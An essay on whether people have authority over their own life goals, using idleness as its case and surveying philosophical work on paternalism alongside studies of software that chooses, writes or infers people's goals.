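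Someone could aspire to idleness too. A woman who has always been busy may suspect that an empty afternoon has some value beyond the relief she feels on holiday. In her first months without work, she makes herself sit in the garden but gets up every ten minutes. But learning to value idleness is itself a kind of self-improvement, so she won't really be idle until she stops trying to learn it.

Callard's idea may help the discouraged man more. If other people wait for him to want a job before they offer him one, he may never want it. But he could try the workshop because he dimly remembers something good about making things, and find out whether he can care about it again.

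However, effort alone can't make a goal a person's own. A cult recruit may also feel that he doesn't yet see the point of the cult's rules and work hard to see it. To tell him apart from the music student, we would have to ask, as Christman and Oshana do, whether he would accept his teachers' methods if he understood them and whether he is free to leave.

### Borrowed goals that are good and chosen goals that are bad

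The student who becomes a doctor for his father's sake may turn out to love medicine. His goal wasn't his own when he chose it, but it was good for him by nearly every theory of well-being. If he later learns why he chose it and is glad he did, it has probably become his own as well. The contented idler's goal could pass all five tests in the table, and so be entirely her own, yet still be bad for her if she later becomes listless.

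Substantive theories of autonomy judge whether a goal is a person's own partly by what the goal is. On other theories, a test of autonomy can only give reason to doubt that a stated goal is what the person would choose if she were well and had decent options. If a depressed person says she wants to be idle, that doubt is a good reason to treat her depression and then ask her again. It doesn't show that idleness is bad for her or which goal would be better. Whether anyone else may decide for her in the meantime depends on who has the authority.

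## Who has the authority to decide

A person has authority over her goals when other people ought to respect her decisions about them, whether or not those decisions are good. Suppose the contented idler announces at forty that she is going to stop working. Her family, neighbours, doctor and government may all have views about this, and some may think the decision is partly theirs.

Some of their claims rest on knowledge. Her parents have known her all her life and may remember other enthusiasms that didn't last. Her community has long experience of how lives turn out, much of it preserved in customs such as working until sixty-five. A psychologist knows how people with a lot of free time usually fare. The state has statistics on millions of people but very little information about her. She knows what she enjoys and how her working days have felt.

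Other claims to decide her goals rest on what she owes. If she has a child, the child needs her support. Her community helped bring her up, and the state protects her and expects taxes in return. Experts can ask her to listen, but she owes them little else. Her own claim rests on having to live the life herself.

Knowing what is good for a person doesn't by itself entitle anyone to overrule her choice of goals. But she has to pay her debts even if she understands her own good perfectly.

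Overruling the idler for her own good would be paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an act as paternalistic if the person it affects would prefer not to be treated that way, and its only justification is that it makes her better off. A husband who hides the sleeping pills from his depressed wife may fit this definition, and so may a philosophy department that makes its students take logic. But if the idler's father objects to her plan because he needs her help with his rent, he is defending his own interests, which isn't paternalism.

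### Mill's case for the person

The classic argument for leaving people to run their own lives comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill holds that society may use force or the pressure of public opinion against an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant", though it is a good reason to argue with her, persuade her or beg her to reconsider. His case runs roughly as follows:

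1. Even the most ordinary person knows far more about her own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can.
2. She also cares most about how her life goes. Apart from people who are strongly attached to her, others have only a trifling interest in it.
3. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions about people, which may be false, or may be true of most people and false of her.
4. Choosing a plan of life exercises observation, judgment and self-control, which develop only through use. Someone who lets the world choose for him needs only an "ape-like" ability to imitate.

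Mill concludes that the mistakes people make against advice do less harm than letting others force them into what they consider good for them.

The argument that a person knows her own life best and cares most about it is stronger against the state than against her family. A government that wants to stop a contented idler knows only how such people fare on average, and has little reason to care about her in particular. But if an idler is unwell, her husband may know better than she does that her moods follow a pattern, and at the moment he may care more about her future than she does. Even a contented idler knows only her own past. A neighbour who stopped work ten years ago has a better idea of what the tenth year is like, though not of how the idler would respond to it.

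Mill gives custom some weight because it is evidence of what other people have learned. But he says their experience may have been too narrow, they may have misread it, or a custom that suits most people may not suit a particular person. He argues that it is harder to fit someone with a life than with a coat, and even a coat has to be made to measure or chosen from a whole warehouse.

Mill also considers the objection that the law should repress drunkenness, gambling and idleness because long experience has shown that they make people unhappy. He answers that society already has a person's whole childhood to make her capable of sensible conduct. In his view, a majority at least understands its own interests when it legislates about duties to others, but often consults only its own distaste when it legislates about private life. He also argues that if a way of life is harmful, seeing it will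 put people off. That argument works for drunkenness, but an idler may be cheerful for twenty years before his troubles come, and many people may imitate him in that time.

Mill thought an energetic character could always do more good than an indolent one. He allowed people to think less of an idler, avoid her and warn their friends about her, but not to make her life uncomfortable as a punishment.

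### Predictable mistakes

Mill's argument depends partly on how well people look after themselves, and psychologists have since collected much evidence on this. In *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly (2013) uses that evidence to defend "coercive paternalism", meaning laws that stop people from making serious mistakes that would harm them. She would ban cigarettes, limit how much debt people can take on and make them save more. Conly presents this as an unpopular position, but Jessica Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, observes that philosophers habitually treat opposition to paternalism as the status quo and then present some limited form of paternalism as controversial.

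Conly cites research showing that people think misfortunes are less likely to happen to them than to others, even random ones like being struck by lightning. Her best example is pensions. Nearly everyone wants to be able to retire, yet whether employees join a pension plan depends largely on whether the company enrols them automatically. Those who stay out usually have nothing against joining but never get round to it, which suggests that having a lot at stake doesn't make people more careful.

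Conly challenges Mill's assumption that people who care about their happiness, and are free to change their ways, will do so. She thinks he underestimated inertia and people's reluctance to admit that they are making themselves worse off. She also doubts that leaving people alone produces the variety he hoped for, since they tend to conform even when nobody makes them. Anyone would grab the glass from a friend who had mistaken antifreeze for a sports drink and was about to drink it. Conly thinks the friend's mistake differs from a smoker's only in degree. She judges a paternalistic law by whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including the resentment it causes.

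However, most of Conly's evidence is about how people pursue their goals. The employee who never joins the pension plan does want to retire, and a law that enrols him helps him do it. Conly limits paternalism to helping people reach their own goals, and she rejects the idea that some lives are better for people regardless of what they want. She also wouldn't let the state choose anyone's career or spouse, because nobody can predict well enough who will succeed or be happy. Publishers rejected J. K. Rowling twelve times, for example. On Conly's view, then, the state might make the contented idler save more than 390,000 in case prices rise, but it wouldn't forbid her to stop work.

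Inertia isn't an argument against idleness in particular, since someone who never gets round to joining a pension plan may also never get round to leaving a career he dislikes. The pension studies can identify the mistake because the researchers know what the employees want, but nobody has comparable evidence about which of two final goals is mistaken.

Conly has to explain why lawmakers would do better than the people they protect, since they have the same biases. She answers that people judge more soberly when they aren't facing the temptation themselves. This is plausible for cigarettes but less so for idleness, because politicians who have spent their careers competing for office are hardly neutral about whether ambition is worth it.

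### Respecting a bad decision

Stephen Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, argues that people have authority over their own lives because they are entitled to demand autonomy from others, even when they would be better off without it. He distinguishes this entitlement from the benefit of autonomy, as when making her own choices is part of what makes a woman's life go well. If people had this authority only because they were the best judges of their own good, each new study of human error would weaken it.

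Darwall illustrates the difference with broccoli. When a small child protests against eating it, her parents may give the protest little or no weight in itself and decide on the basis of what is good for her. When she comes home in middle age, they may still think she would be healthier if she ate her greens. They might even take into account how much she values making her own decisions, and conclude that pressing her to eat the broccoli would do her good on balance. Darwall thinks they would almost certainly be wrong, but even if they were right, they would be treating her disrespectfully, because it isn't for them to work out whether her choice should count.

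He also shows that a demand for respect works differently from a good that people should maximise. Suppose that if you interfered with one person's choices, the sight would shock somebody else out of interfering with a third person's in exactly the same way. If autonomy were only a valuable state of affairs, you would have no reason to hold back, since one person suffers interference either way. But if the first person is entitled to demand that you respect his choices, you should leave him alone.

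Steven Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, treats autonomy as one component of well-being, but notes that many people think it has value beyond that. They believe, for instance, that a doctor must respect a patient's autonomous refusal of life-saving treatment even if the treatment is clearly in her overall interest. That belief is easier to explain on Darwall's view than on a view that weighs her autonomy against the rest of her well-being.

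Seana Shiffrin's account of paternalism explains what the broccoli-pushing parents do wrong. She thinks the main fault in paternalism is that one person substitutes his judgment for another's on a matter that is the other person's to decide. Michael Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, quotes her description of this as an "intrusion into and insult to" a person's range of agency. Paternalism needn't restrict anyone's freedom. On Cholbi's account, offering to pay the discouraged idler to take a job is paternalistic if the person offering does so because he thinks the man can't be trusted to see what is good for him, but not if an employer offers the same wage because he needs a joiner.

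Someone can do what a person wants and still commit the fault. Daniel Groll's *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012) describes, and goes on to question, the common view that when only someone's own good is at stake, respecting her will means doing what she wills *because* she wills it. Suppose the contented idler's brother stops objecting only after investigating and concluding that idleness will suit her. He has reached the right result, but he still thinks the decision needed his approval.

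Cholbi holds that the wrong comes in degrees, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Someone who asks a spendthrift friend not to buy her a birthday present interferes with the friend's judgment less than someone who secretly disables the advertisements on the friend's computer. He argues that an intervention is worse when it bypasses an ability more central to a person's identity, and he uses this to explain why overriding people's ends is generally more objectionable than overriding their choice of means. A sister who hides the idler's credit card for a week to protect the idler's savings wrongs her less than one who secretly gets her a job to cure her of wanting to be idle.

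### A right to do wrong

In *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981), Jeremy Waldron argued that people can have a right to do things that are morally wrong. His examples include a man who wins a lottery fairly, spends all the money on racehorses and champagne, and gives nothing to a desperately deserving charity. The man acts wrongly, but nobody may force him to give.

A person can have a right to do something and still be wrong to do it. Whether he acts wrongly depends on his reasons, while his right means that other people have a duty not to stop him, though they may still criticise him.

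Waldron also argues that a right covering only morally innocent choices would protect little beyond trivial ones, such as which sock to put on first. People have rights to choose in areas that are important to who they are, such as politics, friendship and work, and a person can usually get important choices morally wrong.

If a right can protect a choice that is morally wrong, it can presumably protect one that is merely bad for the person who makes it. The contented idler's relatives may therefore be correct that she is wasting her life and still have no right to stop her. Waldron's argument doesn't cover wrongs that violate someone else's rights, so it doesn't entitle the supported idler to his sister's money.

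Y. Michael Barilan (2011), in *Respect for Personal Autonomy, Human Dignity, and the Problems of Self-Directedness*, extends this protection to choices that aren't fully autonomous. He argues that forcibly suppressing a competent person's irrational or self-harming acts still offends human dignity. This matters for the discouraged idler, because his goal fails several tests of whether it is his own, but that doesn't give anyone else the authority to decide for him.

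### The last word on a goal one disowns

David Enoch distinguishes two meanings of autonomy in *Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022). A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it, and non-alienation if her life fits her own deep commitments. A student who went into medicine for his father's sake and came to love it has non-alienation, though he hardly had sovereignty over the choice.

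Conversely, a person can be sovereign over his life and still be alienated from it. Suppose the discouraged idler made idleness his goal five years ago and has come to despise it. He says he never meant to live this way, but when a friend asks whether he wants to try something else, he says no, and nobody overrules him.

Now suppose his friend could secretly arrange for him to drift into a job at the workshop. His life might then fit his values much better, but the friend would have made the decision. Enoch thinks that autonomy makes a life better, other things being equal. If that is true both of living by one's values and of making one's own decisions, the friend seems to have a reason to arrange the job and a reason not to. Darwall would say that the man is entitled to refuse, and that the friend may not override this right to make the man's life fit his values better.

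In practice, the friend can often avoid the choice by pointing out that the man has complained about his own goal for years and asking him again on a better day. If the man then changes his mind, he gains a life that fits him and still makes the decision himself. If he still refuses, his contempt for his own goal is a reason to keep asking, though this can eventually become bullying.

### Whether autonomy is worth anything without a good goal

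Joseph Raz valued autonomy as highly as Mill did, but in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he argued that an autonomous life is valuable only if the person spends it on worthwhile projects and relationships. We don't think better of a murderer because he freely chose to kill, and if anything we think worse of him.

Autonomy also requires a decent range of options. Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and can't get out. He has enough food to stay alive, and he can choose whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear, but these choices don't let him shape his life. Raz concludes that governments should help provide worthwhile options and may discourage worthless ones. By this argument, the discouraged idler has a claim to better prospects than the string of rejections he has had.

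Raz nevertheless puts strict limits on force. Prison deprives people of good options along with bad ones, and threatening them with it subjects them to another's will. He therefore allows the state to coerce people only to prevent harm. It may use subsidies, taxes and advertising to encourage better lives, but it may not imprison people for living worthless ones. A government that followed Raz might fund evening classes in the hope that the contented idler would leave her garden to attend. Raz also thought there were many worthwhile ways to live, too varied for anyone to combine in one life, so the government would have to consider whether idleness is one of them.

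Jonathan Quong replied in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that the state shouldn't rank ways of life at all. Suppose everyone already has a fair share of money, and the idler could pay for an evening class but prefers not to. If the government taxes her to make the class cheaper because classes are better for people than gardens, it seems to assume that she can't be trusted to spend her share well. Quong regards such a negative judgment of people's abilities as the core of paternalism, even when no force is involved. He also argues that reasonable people will always disagree about how to live, so a state that acts on one answer can't justify itself to all of them.

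A subsidy doesn't always imply such a judgment. It might pay for a class that many people want but nobody will run until thirty of them sign up together. Quong's objection applies better to subsidies justified only by the claim that people have poor taste. It also concerns what states do, whereas the idler's brother can believe that her way of life is worthless, and tell her so, without claiming to speak for her fellow citizens.

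### Checking that a choice is voluntary

Most opponents of paternalism accept some interference. In Mill's example, a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Anyone may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, others should warn him and then let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

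Joel Feinberg developed this into a general position, soft paternalism, in *Harm to Self* (1986). On this view, others may stop a person from harming himself only if his choice is not voluntary enough, or while they find out whether it is. They should check whether he knows the relevant facts, is acting under pressure, or is ill or drunk. If his choice is voluntary enough, they must not interfere, however foolish it is. How voluntary it must be depends on how serious and permanent the harm could be.

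Soft paternalism calls for little interference with the contented idler. Her employer might wait a week before acting on her resignation letter. The unwell idler's doctor has grounds to ask her to put off any permanent decision until treatment has had a chance to work, but not to choose a goal for her. The discouraged idler knows his situation and nobody is threatening him, so he would probably pass the check. A soft paternalist could then offer him work but not press him to take it.

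Soft paternalists are tempted to treat their dislike of a choice as proof that it isn't voluntary. Ben Davies suggests in *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift* that the real basis for interfering is often a hunch that the person can't be competent. If a psychiatrist counts a patient's wish to be idle as a symptom of depression, and then cites the depression to disregard the wish, nobody who wants to be idle could be judged competent. The psychiatrist needs independent signs of illness, such as the patient losing interest in friends she used to enjoy seeing.

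Conly objects that being informed comes in degrees. A motorcyclist who rides without a helmet may know the statistics and still not vividly imagine lying in a hospital bed. Conly thinks most people only sort of know the facts for most of their lives, so the boundary Feinberg needs doesn't exist. But many boundaries are useful even though the difference they mark is a matter of degree. The law lets people vote at eighteen although nobody matures overnight, and a doctor can tell delirium from ordinary short-sightedness without being able to say exactly where delirium begins.

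Other critics deny that voluntariness should settle the matter. In *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, Kalle Grill (2010) explains Feinberg's view as a rule that a law's benefit to a person doesn't count at all as a reason to restrict him, rather than being a reason that his liberty outweighs. Grill objects that this rule would sometimes require others to let people unintentionally do themselves severe harm. For example, a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet intends to feel the wind in his hair, not to hit his head. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Richard Arneson argues that the principled arguments against overriding voluntary choices all fail, even for someone who believes in a right to self-determination.

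These objections are most persuasive when the possible loss is enormous and the restriction is small, as with helmet laws. A ban on idleness would be the opposite case, because it would control most of a person's waking life to prevent a harm that may never come.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein tried to help people without judging their goals. In *Nudge* (2008), they recommended arranging choices so that people tend to pick the option that makes them better off "as judged by themselves", but remain free to pick another. The standard example is automatic enrolment in a pension plan, which employees can leave.

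Conly thinks nudging combines the faults of the alternatives, because it fails to respect people's judgment by working on their biases instead of their reason, and still leaves them free to go on smoking. Robert Sugden objects to Thaler and Sunstein's standard, which is what people would judge to be better for them. To apply it, Thaler and Sunstein seem to need to know what people would prefer if they made no errors. Sugden, with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, argued in 2016 that this pictures each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have found plenty of evidence that people make such errors, but no evidence that this rational agent exists.

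Suppose a cafeteria customer takes whichever is at the front, cake or fruit. Someone who wants to arrange the food to match what the customer really prefers may find that the customer has no such preference. Position is irrelevant to which food is better, but removing its influence doesn't necessarily reveal a hidden preference for fruit.

Sunstein replied in 2018 that the standard often gives a clear answer. A satellite navigator nudges drivers toward a destination they have already chosen, and many smokers plainly want help to stop. But he accepted that in other cases people would be content with whichever outcome the nudge produced, so the standard doesn't determine which outcome is better.

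Life goals seem especially likely to fall into this last group. One company might move all its staff to a 15-hour week at age forty unless they object, while another keeps them on 40 hours unless they ask to cut down. An employee with no strong views stays with the default in either company. Ten years later she is glad of what she has, whether that is a garden and slow mornings or a senior job and a team she is proud of. Either company could claim to have made her better off as judged by herself, but not to have left the choice entirely to her. Nor could it have avoided setting a default, because her contract has to state some number of hours.

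Sugden would rather give people more opportunities than steer them towards what they supposedly want. Under this approach, both companies should make it easy for her to switch and tell her regularly that she can, though she may still never get round to it.

### Surfers, sisters and public money

The supported idler may owe something to other people. Mill said that punishing idleness by law is tyranny unless the person lives on public support or is breaking a contract by not working. He would also allow compulsory labour for a man who fails to support his children, if nothing else will make him support them.

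For Mill, the offence is the broken duty, not the way of life that led to it. A father who leaves his children hungry because he is idle wrongs them in the same way as one who puts their food money into a sound investment. If a court makes the idle father pay, it enforces his children's claim without ruling on how he should spend the rest of his time.

In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), John Rawls wrote that those who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves and have no claim to public funds. His theory of justice compares people's shares of "primary goods", such as income and opportunities, which are useful for almost any plan of life. Rawls suggested adding leisure to these goods. Someone who could work but won't has a standard working day of extra leisure, which Rawls proposed to count as equal to all the primary goods that the worst-off workers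 have.

A surfer who never works has 40 more free hours a week than someone with a full-time job. Rawls counts those extra hours as the fair share of a surfer who has chosen to take it in free time. If the surfer also wanted money, he would be asking for more than the workers get.

Philippe Van Parijs argued in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991) that everyone should have an unconditional income, including surfers. He imagines two people with equal abilities. Crazy wants a high income and will work hard for it, while Lazy would rather have free time. Van Parijs holds that a liberal state shouldn't favour either person's idea of a good life. He agrees that Lazy has no claim to what Crazy makes by his own effort, but some of what Crazy uses was made by neither of them. If the two begin with equal plots of land and Crazy wants to farm both, he should pay rent for Lazy's plot, and Lazy can live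 on the rent without exploiting anyone.

Van Parijs applies the same reasoning to inherited wealth and then to jobs. When more people want jobs than can get them, people with good jobs earn more than it would take to get someone to do the work. He regards this surplus as a kind of rent on a scarce resource. He concludes that someone who leaves his share of the jobs to others, as the surfer does, should get part of the surplus through taxes on those who work.

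How little a person would have to work depends on the size of the share. If he needs 300 a week to live on and can earn 20 an hour, he would still have to work 10 hours a week with a share of 100, but with a share of 300 he could surf all week without working.

Jon Elster thought most people would see an unconditional income as a way for the lazy to exploit the industrious. The political theorist Stuart White has developed this into a reciprocity argument that people who willingly share in the benefits of a cooperative economy owe a productive contribution in return if they can make one. The comparison between jobs and land is also doubtful, because land exists whether or not anybody works, while the value of a job comes largely from people doing it. Van Parijs can reply that this is why he would tax only the surplus and leave workers the rest, though the surplus is very hard to measure.

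Even if Van Parijs is right, his argument doesn't justify how the supported idler lives now. The idler would have a claim on everyone who holds more than an equal share of common resources. That may not include his sister, who works 30 hours a week at an ordinary wage to support them both. An income from the state also wouldn't entitle him to the ten hours of chores she does for him. If he earned his own 300 and did his own chores, he could be idle for the rest of the week without owing her an explanation.

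## What happens when software chooses, writes or infers goals

A person with authority over her goals can still let software help set them. She might ask it which of her goals to start with, have it write goals for her, or let it infer from her behaviour what she seems to want. Researchers have tried all three. They have mostly measured how people feel about the resulting goals, and sometimes whether people act on them.

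### Feeling that a goal is one's own

Psychologists call the feeling that something is "mine" psychological ownership. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) uses the account of Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks, who argued that this feeling grows when people control a thing, know it well and put something of themselves into it. Writing down a goal usually involves all three.

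Self-concordance, an idea from Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot, is the degree to which a goal expresses a person's lasting interests and values. Researchers usually measure it by asking people why they pursue the goal. Enjoyment and conviction raise the score, while guilt and outside pressure lower it.

A goal can have one of these properties without the other. The student who wrote "become a doctor" for his father's sake may feel that the goal is his even though medicine doesn't interest him. A keen swimmer may think of a training target as her coach's even though it suits her. Neither measure shows whether a goal is a person's own in the philosophers' sense, since a hypnotist could also produce the feeling of ownership.

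### Goals written by GPT-5.2

Chi and colleagues tested how ownership changes when software writes the goals. Early in 2026 they recruited 470 American adults who hadn't already made New Year's resolutions. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including what had been rewarding and what had been frustrating.

The researchers then randomly divided the participants into two groups. The first group read a short explanation of SMART goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and wrote three of their own. For the second group, OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 turned each person's reflection into three SMART goals written in the first person. People in this group retyped their goals word for word, so that both groups did a similar amount of typing.

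| Measure | Self-written goals | Goals written by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| SMART form (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Personal importance (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Confidence of achieving the goal (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Acted on at least two goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the form of the goals and rated the machine-written ones higher. Human raters scored 90 of the goals and also favored the machine-written ones, by 4.29 to 3.06. Chi and colleagues had expected people to feel at least as confident about better-formed goals, but people felt less confident about the machine-written goals, even though they thought those goals would be easier.

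Two weeks later, 332 of the 470 participants came back. Those who had written their own goals remembered them more accurately, although the machine-written goals had more numbers and deadlines to remember. They also reported taking at least one concrete step towards an average of 1.95 of their three goals, compared with 1.43 for participants with machine-written goals.

The SMART score measures only how someone has stated a goal. "Be idle" would score badly, but the woman with the 15-hour plan could write that from 1 March she will do no more than 15 hours of paid work a week and keep 87 hours free. That goal is specific, measurable and achievable, but her critics would dislike it just as much. The measure of action also suits idleness poorly, because it is hard to say what counts as a concrete step towards having nothing planned on Sundays.

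### How much ownership explains

Chi and colleagues argue that people acted less on the machine-written goals partly because they felt less ownership of them. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups is due to a third factor.

By a rough calculation, lower ownership accounts for about 85 per cent of the gap in commitment between the groups. Average ownership was 2.03 points lower in the group with machine-written goals. The published figures imply that, among people in the same group, each extra point of ownership went with about 0.64 extra points of commitment. Multiplying the two gives 1.3 points, out of a total gap of 1.52.

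Ownership accounted for between 84 and 108 per cent of the gap in participants' ratings. A share above 100 means that, with equal ownership, the machine-written goals would have been rated slightly higher, though by too little to distinguish from chance. SMART form explained none of the gap in commitment, importance or confidence. Ownership accounted for only 32 per cent of the gap in action, and the data are compatible with an effect close to zero.

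The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the procedure very probably caused the differences in ownership and action. It is less certain that low ownership caused the inaction, because they measured ownership but did not vary it separately. Chi and colleagues point out that participants rated their ownership before they could act on their goals, so acting can't have raised the ratings. But something else could have affected both ownership and action. For example, GPT-5.2 had only one short reflection to work from. If it gave someone a goal she didn't much care about, she would feel less ownership of it and also do less about it.

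The experiment also varied two things at once, because people who wrote their own goals chose both the aim and the wording, while the others chose neither. A man who wanted to see more of his brother might ignore a well-worded goal about running five kilometres because he doesn't want to run, whoever wrote it. A further experiment could let people choose their aims and have software word them. It could also include goals written by a human coach, since people may feel much the same about any goal that someone else gives them.

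Participants couldn't edit the machine-written goals, though someone using a chatbot at home could. Nobody checked the actions they reported, and people who wrote their own goals may have chosen things they were already doing. Two weeks is also a short time to come to care about a goal, and the reluctant medical student may need years to find out that he loves medicine.

Self-efficacy is a person's general belief that they can do what they set out to do. The loss of commitment that came from feeling less ownership of the goal was about 55 per cent greater for people well below average on this trait than for people well above it. Chi and colleagues expect people with low self-efficacy to be the most likely to ask software for help, though the experiment didn't test that. If they are right, a ready-made goal is a poor choice for the discouraged idler, who after so many rejections may be glad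 to let software choose his goal but then not pursue it.

### Ranking goals by value per hour

An earlier, simpler system let people write their own goals and only chose among them. In *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a web application that asked users for the most important thing they wanted to get done by the end of their lives and gave this goal a value of 100. Users then added other goals, valued each one relative to the first, divided them into milestones and estimated how many hours everything would take. The program calculated each milestone's points per hour of work and recommended the goal containing the highest-scoring milestone.

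Ranking tasks by value per hour favours whatever is quick. Leaving milestones aside, suppose a user's life goal is to write a history of her town, which is worth 100 points and will take 1,000 hours. It scores 0.1 points an hour. Sorting her photographs is worth 5 points and takes 5 hours, so it scores 1 point an hour and goes to the top of the list. She can't correct this by giving the photographs a lower value, because the lowest value the scale allowed was 1, and 1 point for 5 hours of work is still 0.2 an hour, twice the history's score.

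If the photographs were her only small job, the program would delay her book by just five hours. But small jobs keep turning up, and if each new one goes to the top of the list, she will never start writing.

The formula would give the contented idler even stranger advice, ranking idleness below cleaning the oven. Her 25 years without work contain 132,600 free hours, so even at a value of 100, idleness would score less than 0.001 points an hour. The formula counts hours against a goal, but free hours are what she wants.

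Lieder and colleagues tested the program in an experiment with 259 people. One group received its recommendations, a second received goals the software picked at random from their own lists, and a third named their most important goal for the coming week. Participants rated the program's picks as less useful and less interesting than the random ones. The difference in usefulness was small, but the program was meant to do better than chance. Its picks also fitted less well with people's other goals, and those who received them reported less positive emotion, more negative emotion and less intention to use the application again. Satisfaction with the suggestions hardly differed, averaging 0.61 for the program's picks and 0.57 for random ones on a scale from −3 to 3, and people were about equally motivated to pursue them.

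Lieder and colleagues concluded that the estimates of time had outweighed the estimates of value, so the program recommended small jobs people could finish quickly. They also suspect that users underestimated how much more their biggest goals mattered than their smallest. A preference for self-chosen goals would not explain why the random picks did better, because software made those picks too.

The people who named their own goal were more motivated than those who received the program's suggestion, with a median of 8 out of 10 compared with 6.3. Their goals were also more self-concordant, and they planned to spend a median of eight hours on them in the next week, compared with two. Lieder and colleagues take the difference in motivation as a sign that people need to feel autonomous. That may be part of the reason, but the people who named their own goal were rating the one that mattered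 most to them, and a random pick from a list of five would usually miss it. The difference could therefore exist even if nobody minded software choosing their goal.

### Helping people word their own goals

Chi and colleagues recommend that software help people improve goals they have drafted themselves. Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested this kind of help in December 2024. In their experiment, 543 UK adults each named a goal, such as running a marathon or learning to program in Python, and worked on it with one of five chatbots.

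The simplest one worked like a form, explaining what makes a good goal and a good plan and then letting people type. A second gave scripted guidance, one step at a time. A third added examples that GPT-4o had tailored to the person's goal. A fourth gave feedback instead, asking questions until the goal had a date and a measurable outcome. The last combined guidance, examples and feedback.

| Chatbot | Specific goal (0–4) | Quality of plan (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) | Intention to act |
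|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain form | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and examples | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

A good plan tied an action to a definite cue, such as going for a run after getting home from work on Tuesdays. Guidance and feedback made goals more specific and plans much better, but adding tailored examples to the guidance brought no further improvement. None of these features made people more committed, and people were significantly more likely to say they intended to act after using the plain form than after using the chatbot with every feature.

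Schimpf and colleagues suggest that working out the details may have shown people how much effort their goals would take. It may also have made them feel less in charge, as when someone who wants to paint more has to keep telling a chatbot how much and by when. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and it ended before anyone could act on a goal. Its results do suggest that better wording doesn't necessarily make a goal more motivating, even when people choose the goal themselves.

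Chi and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Michel Schimpf, Julian Voigt and Thomas Bohné on career goals. People who used an AI coach made more progress in two weeks than people with no help, but no more than people who answered a matching written questionnaire. The coach was distinctive in making people feel accountable to someone, not in making their goals more self-concordant.

Software can also begin with what people value. *GROW* (Shah, Lalwani and Salam, 2026) describes a chatbot that talks with students about their values and then helps them set goals that fit. It borrows from a survey in which people report how closely their actions match their values in education, relationships, health and leisure. Students can later pause a goal, extend it or make it smaller. Leisure counts as a value, so there is room for an idle afternoon, but the chatbot still turns values into specific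 goals with deadlines, which may make leisure less enjoyable.

### Inferring life goals from a screen

People may also have goals they have never put into words. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) presents Tempo, a system that tries to infer such goals from screenshots of a person's computer. An AI model groups clicks and searches into purposeful actions, then groups the actions into recurring activities. From these it infers "strivings", the psychologist Robert Emmons's word for aims a person keeps returning to.

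On Sapkota's own computer, Tempo grouped classical music videos, food orders, election news and family messages into one activity, coping with homesickness. It combined this with research into a health-monitoring service for relatives and inferred a striving to preserve cultural identity and family ties while living abroad.

The same behaviour can serve many goals, so Tempo also asks users twelve questions about their lives before it starts. Afterwards they can rewrite, merge or delete the goals it has inferred, and move activities from one goal to another. Tempo has to follow these edits when it makes later inferences.

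Sapkota and colleagues tried Tempo with 14 people for a week, followed by a single editing session. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the accuracy of the inferred goals at 1.25 on average, and 80 per cent of the goals scored at least 1. The twelve answers helped Tempo identify people's priorities, but it sometimes relied on them too much. One participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer."

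These ratings show that people agreed with the descriptions, not that they had the goals beforehand. Several participants accepted validating inferences without checking the evidence, and people readily recognise themselves in vague personality descriptions. One participant said Tempo described them in words they would never have chosen but should consider using in future. Someone who takes up such a description may be adopting a new goal, so software that tries to infer people's goals can end up writing them.

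Being watched also changed how people behaved. One participant worked harder than usual and another blocked WhatsApp. The inferred goals leaned towards work, partly because people's relationships and health left few traces on their laptops.

This would be a problem for the contented idler. In her tenth year of saving, her screen would show forty hours of office work a week, which would suggest that she is ambitious. She could correct this in a minute. The discouraged idler's case is harder, because if he hasn't looked at a job advertisement for months, he may not want a job or he may have stopped hoping for one. Only he can say which, and he may not know. Tempo keeps a user's edits until she changes them, so she can overrule its inferences, but any mistake she makes about herself also stays in the system.

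One participant said that when an inferred goal was wrong, "I don't really know what the goal is myself," and wanted Tempo to offer a few alternatives. That might help, but the software would again have a large part in deciding which goals a person considers.

### Motivation and the quality of a goal

The experiment with GPT-5.2 shows that how people get their goals can affect whether they act on them. Whether acting less is bad depends on the goal. Suppose a woman writes a goal of working seventy hours a week until she is promoted, and pursues it until she has lost touch with her friends, while a man retypes a machine-written goal of phoning his sister every Sunday and never does it. Her goal would score higher than his on the study's measures of ownership and action. Chi and colleagues measured the form of the goals and acknowledge that they didn't assess how well the goals fitted people's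 lives or values.

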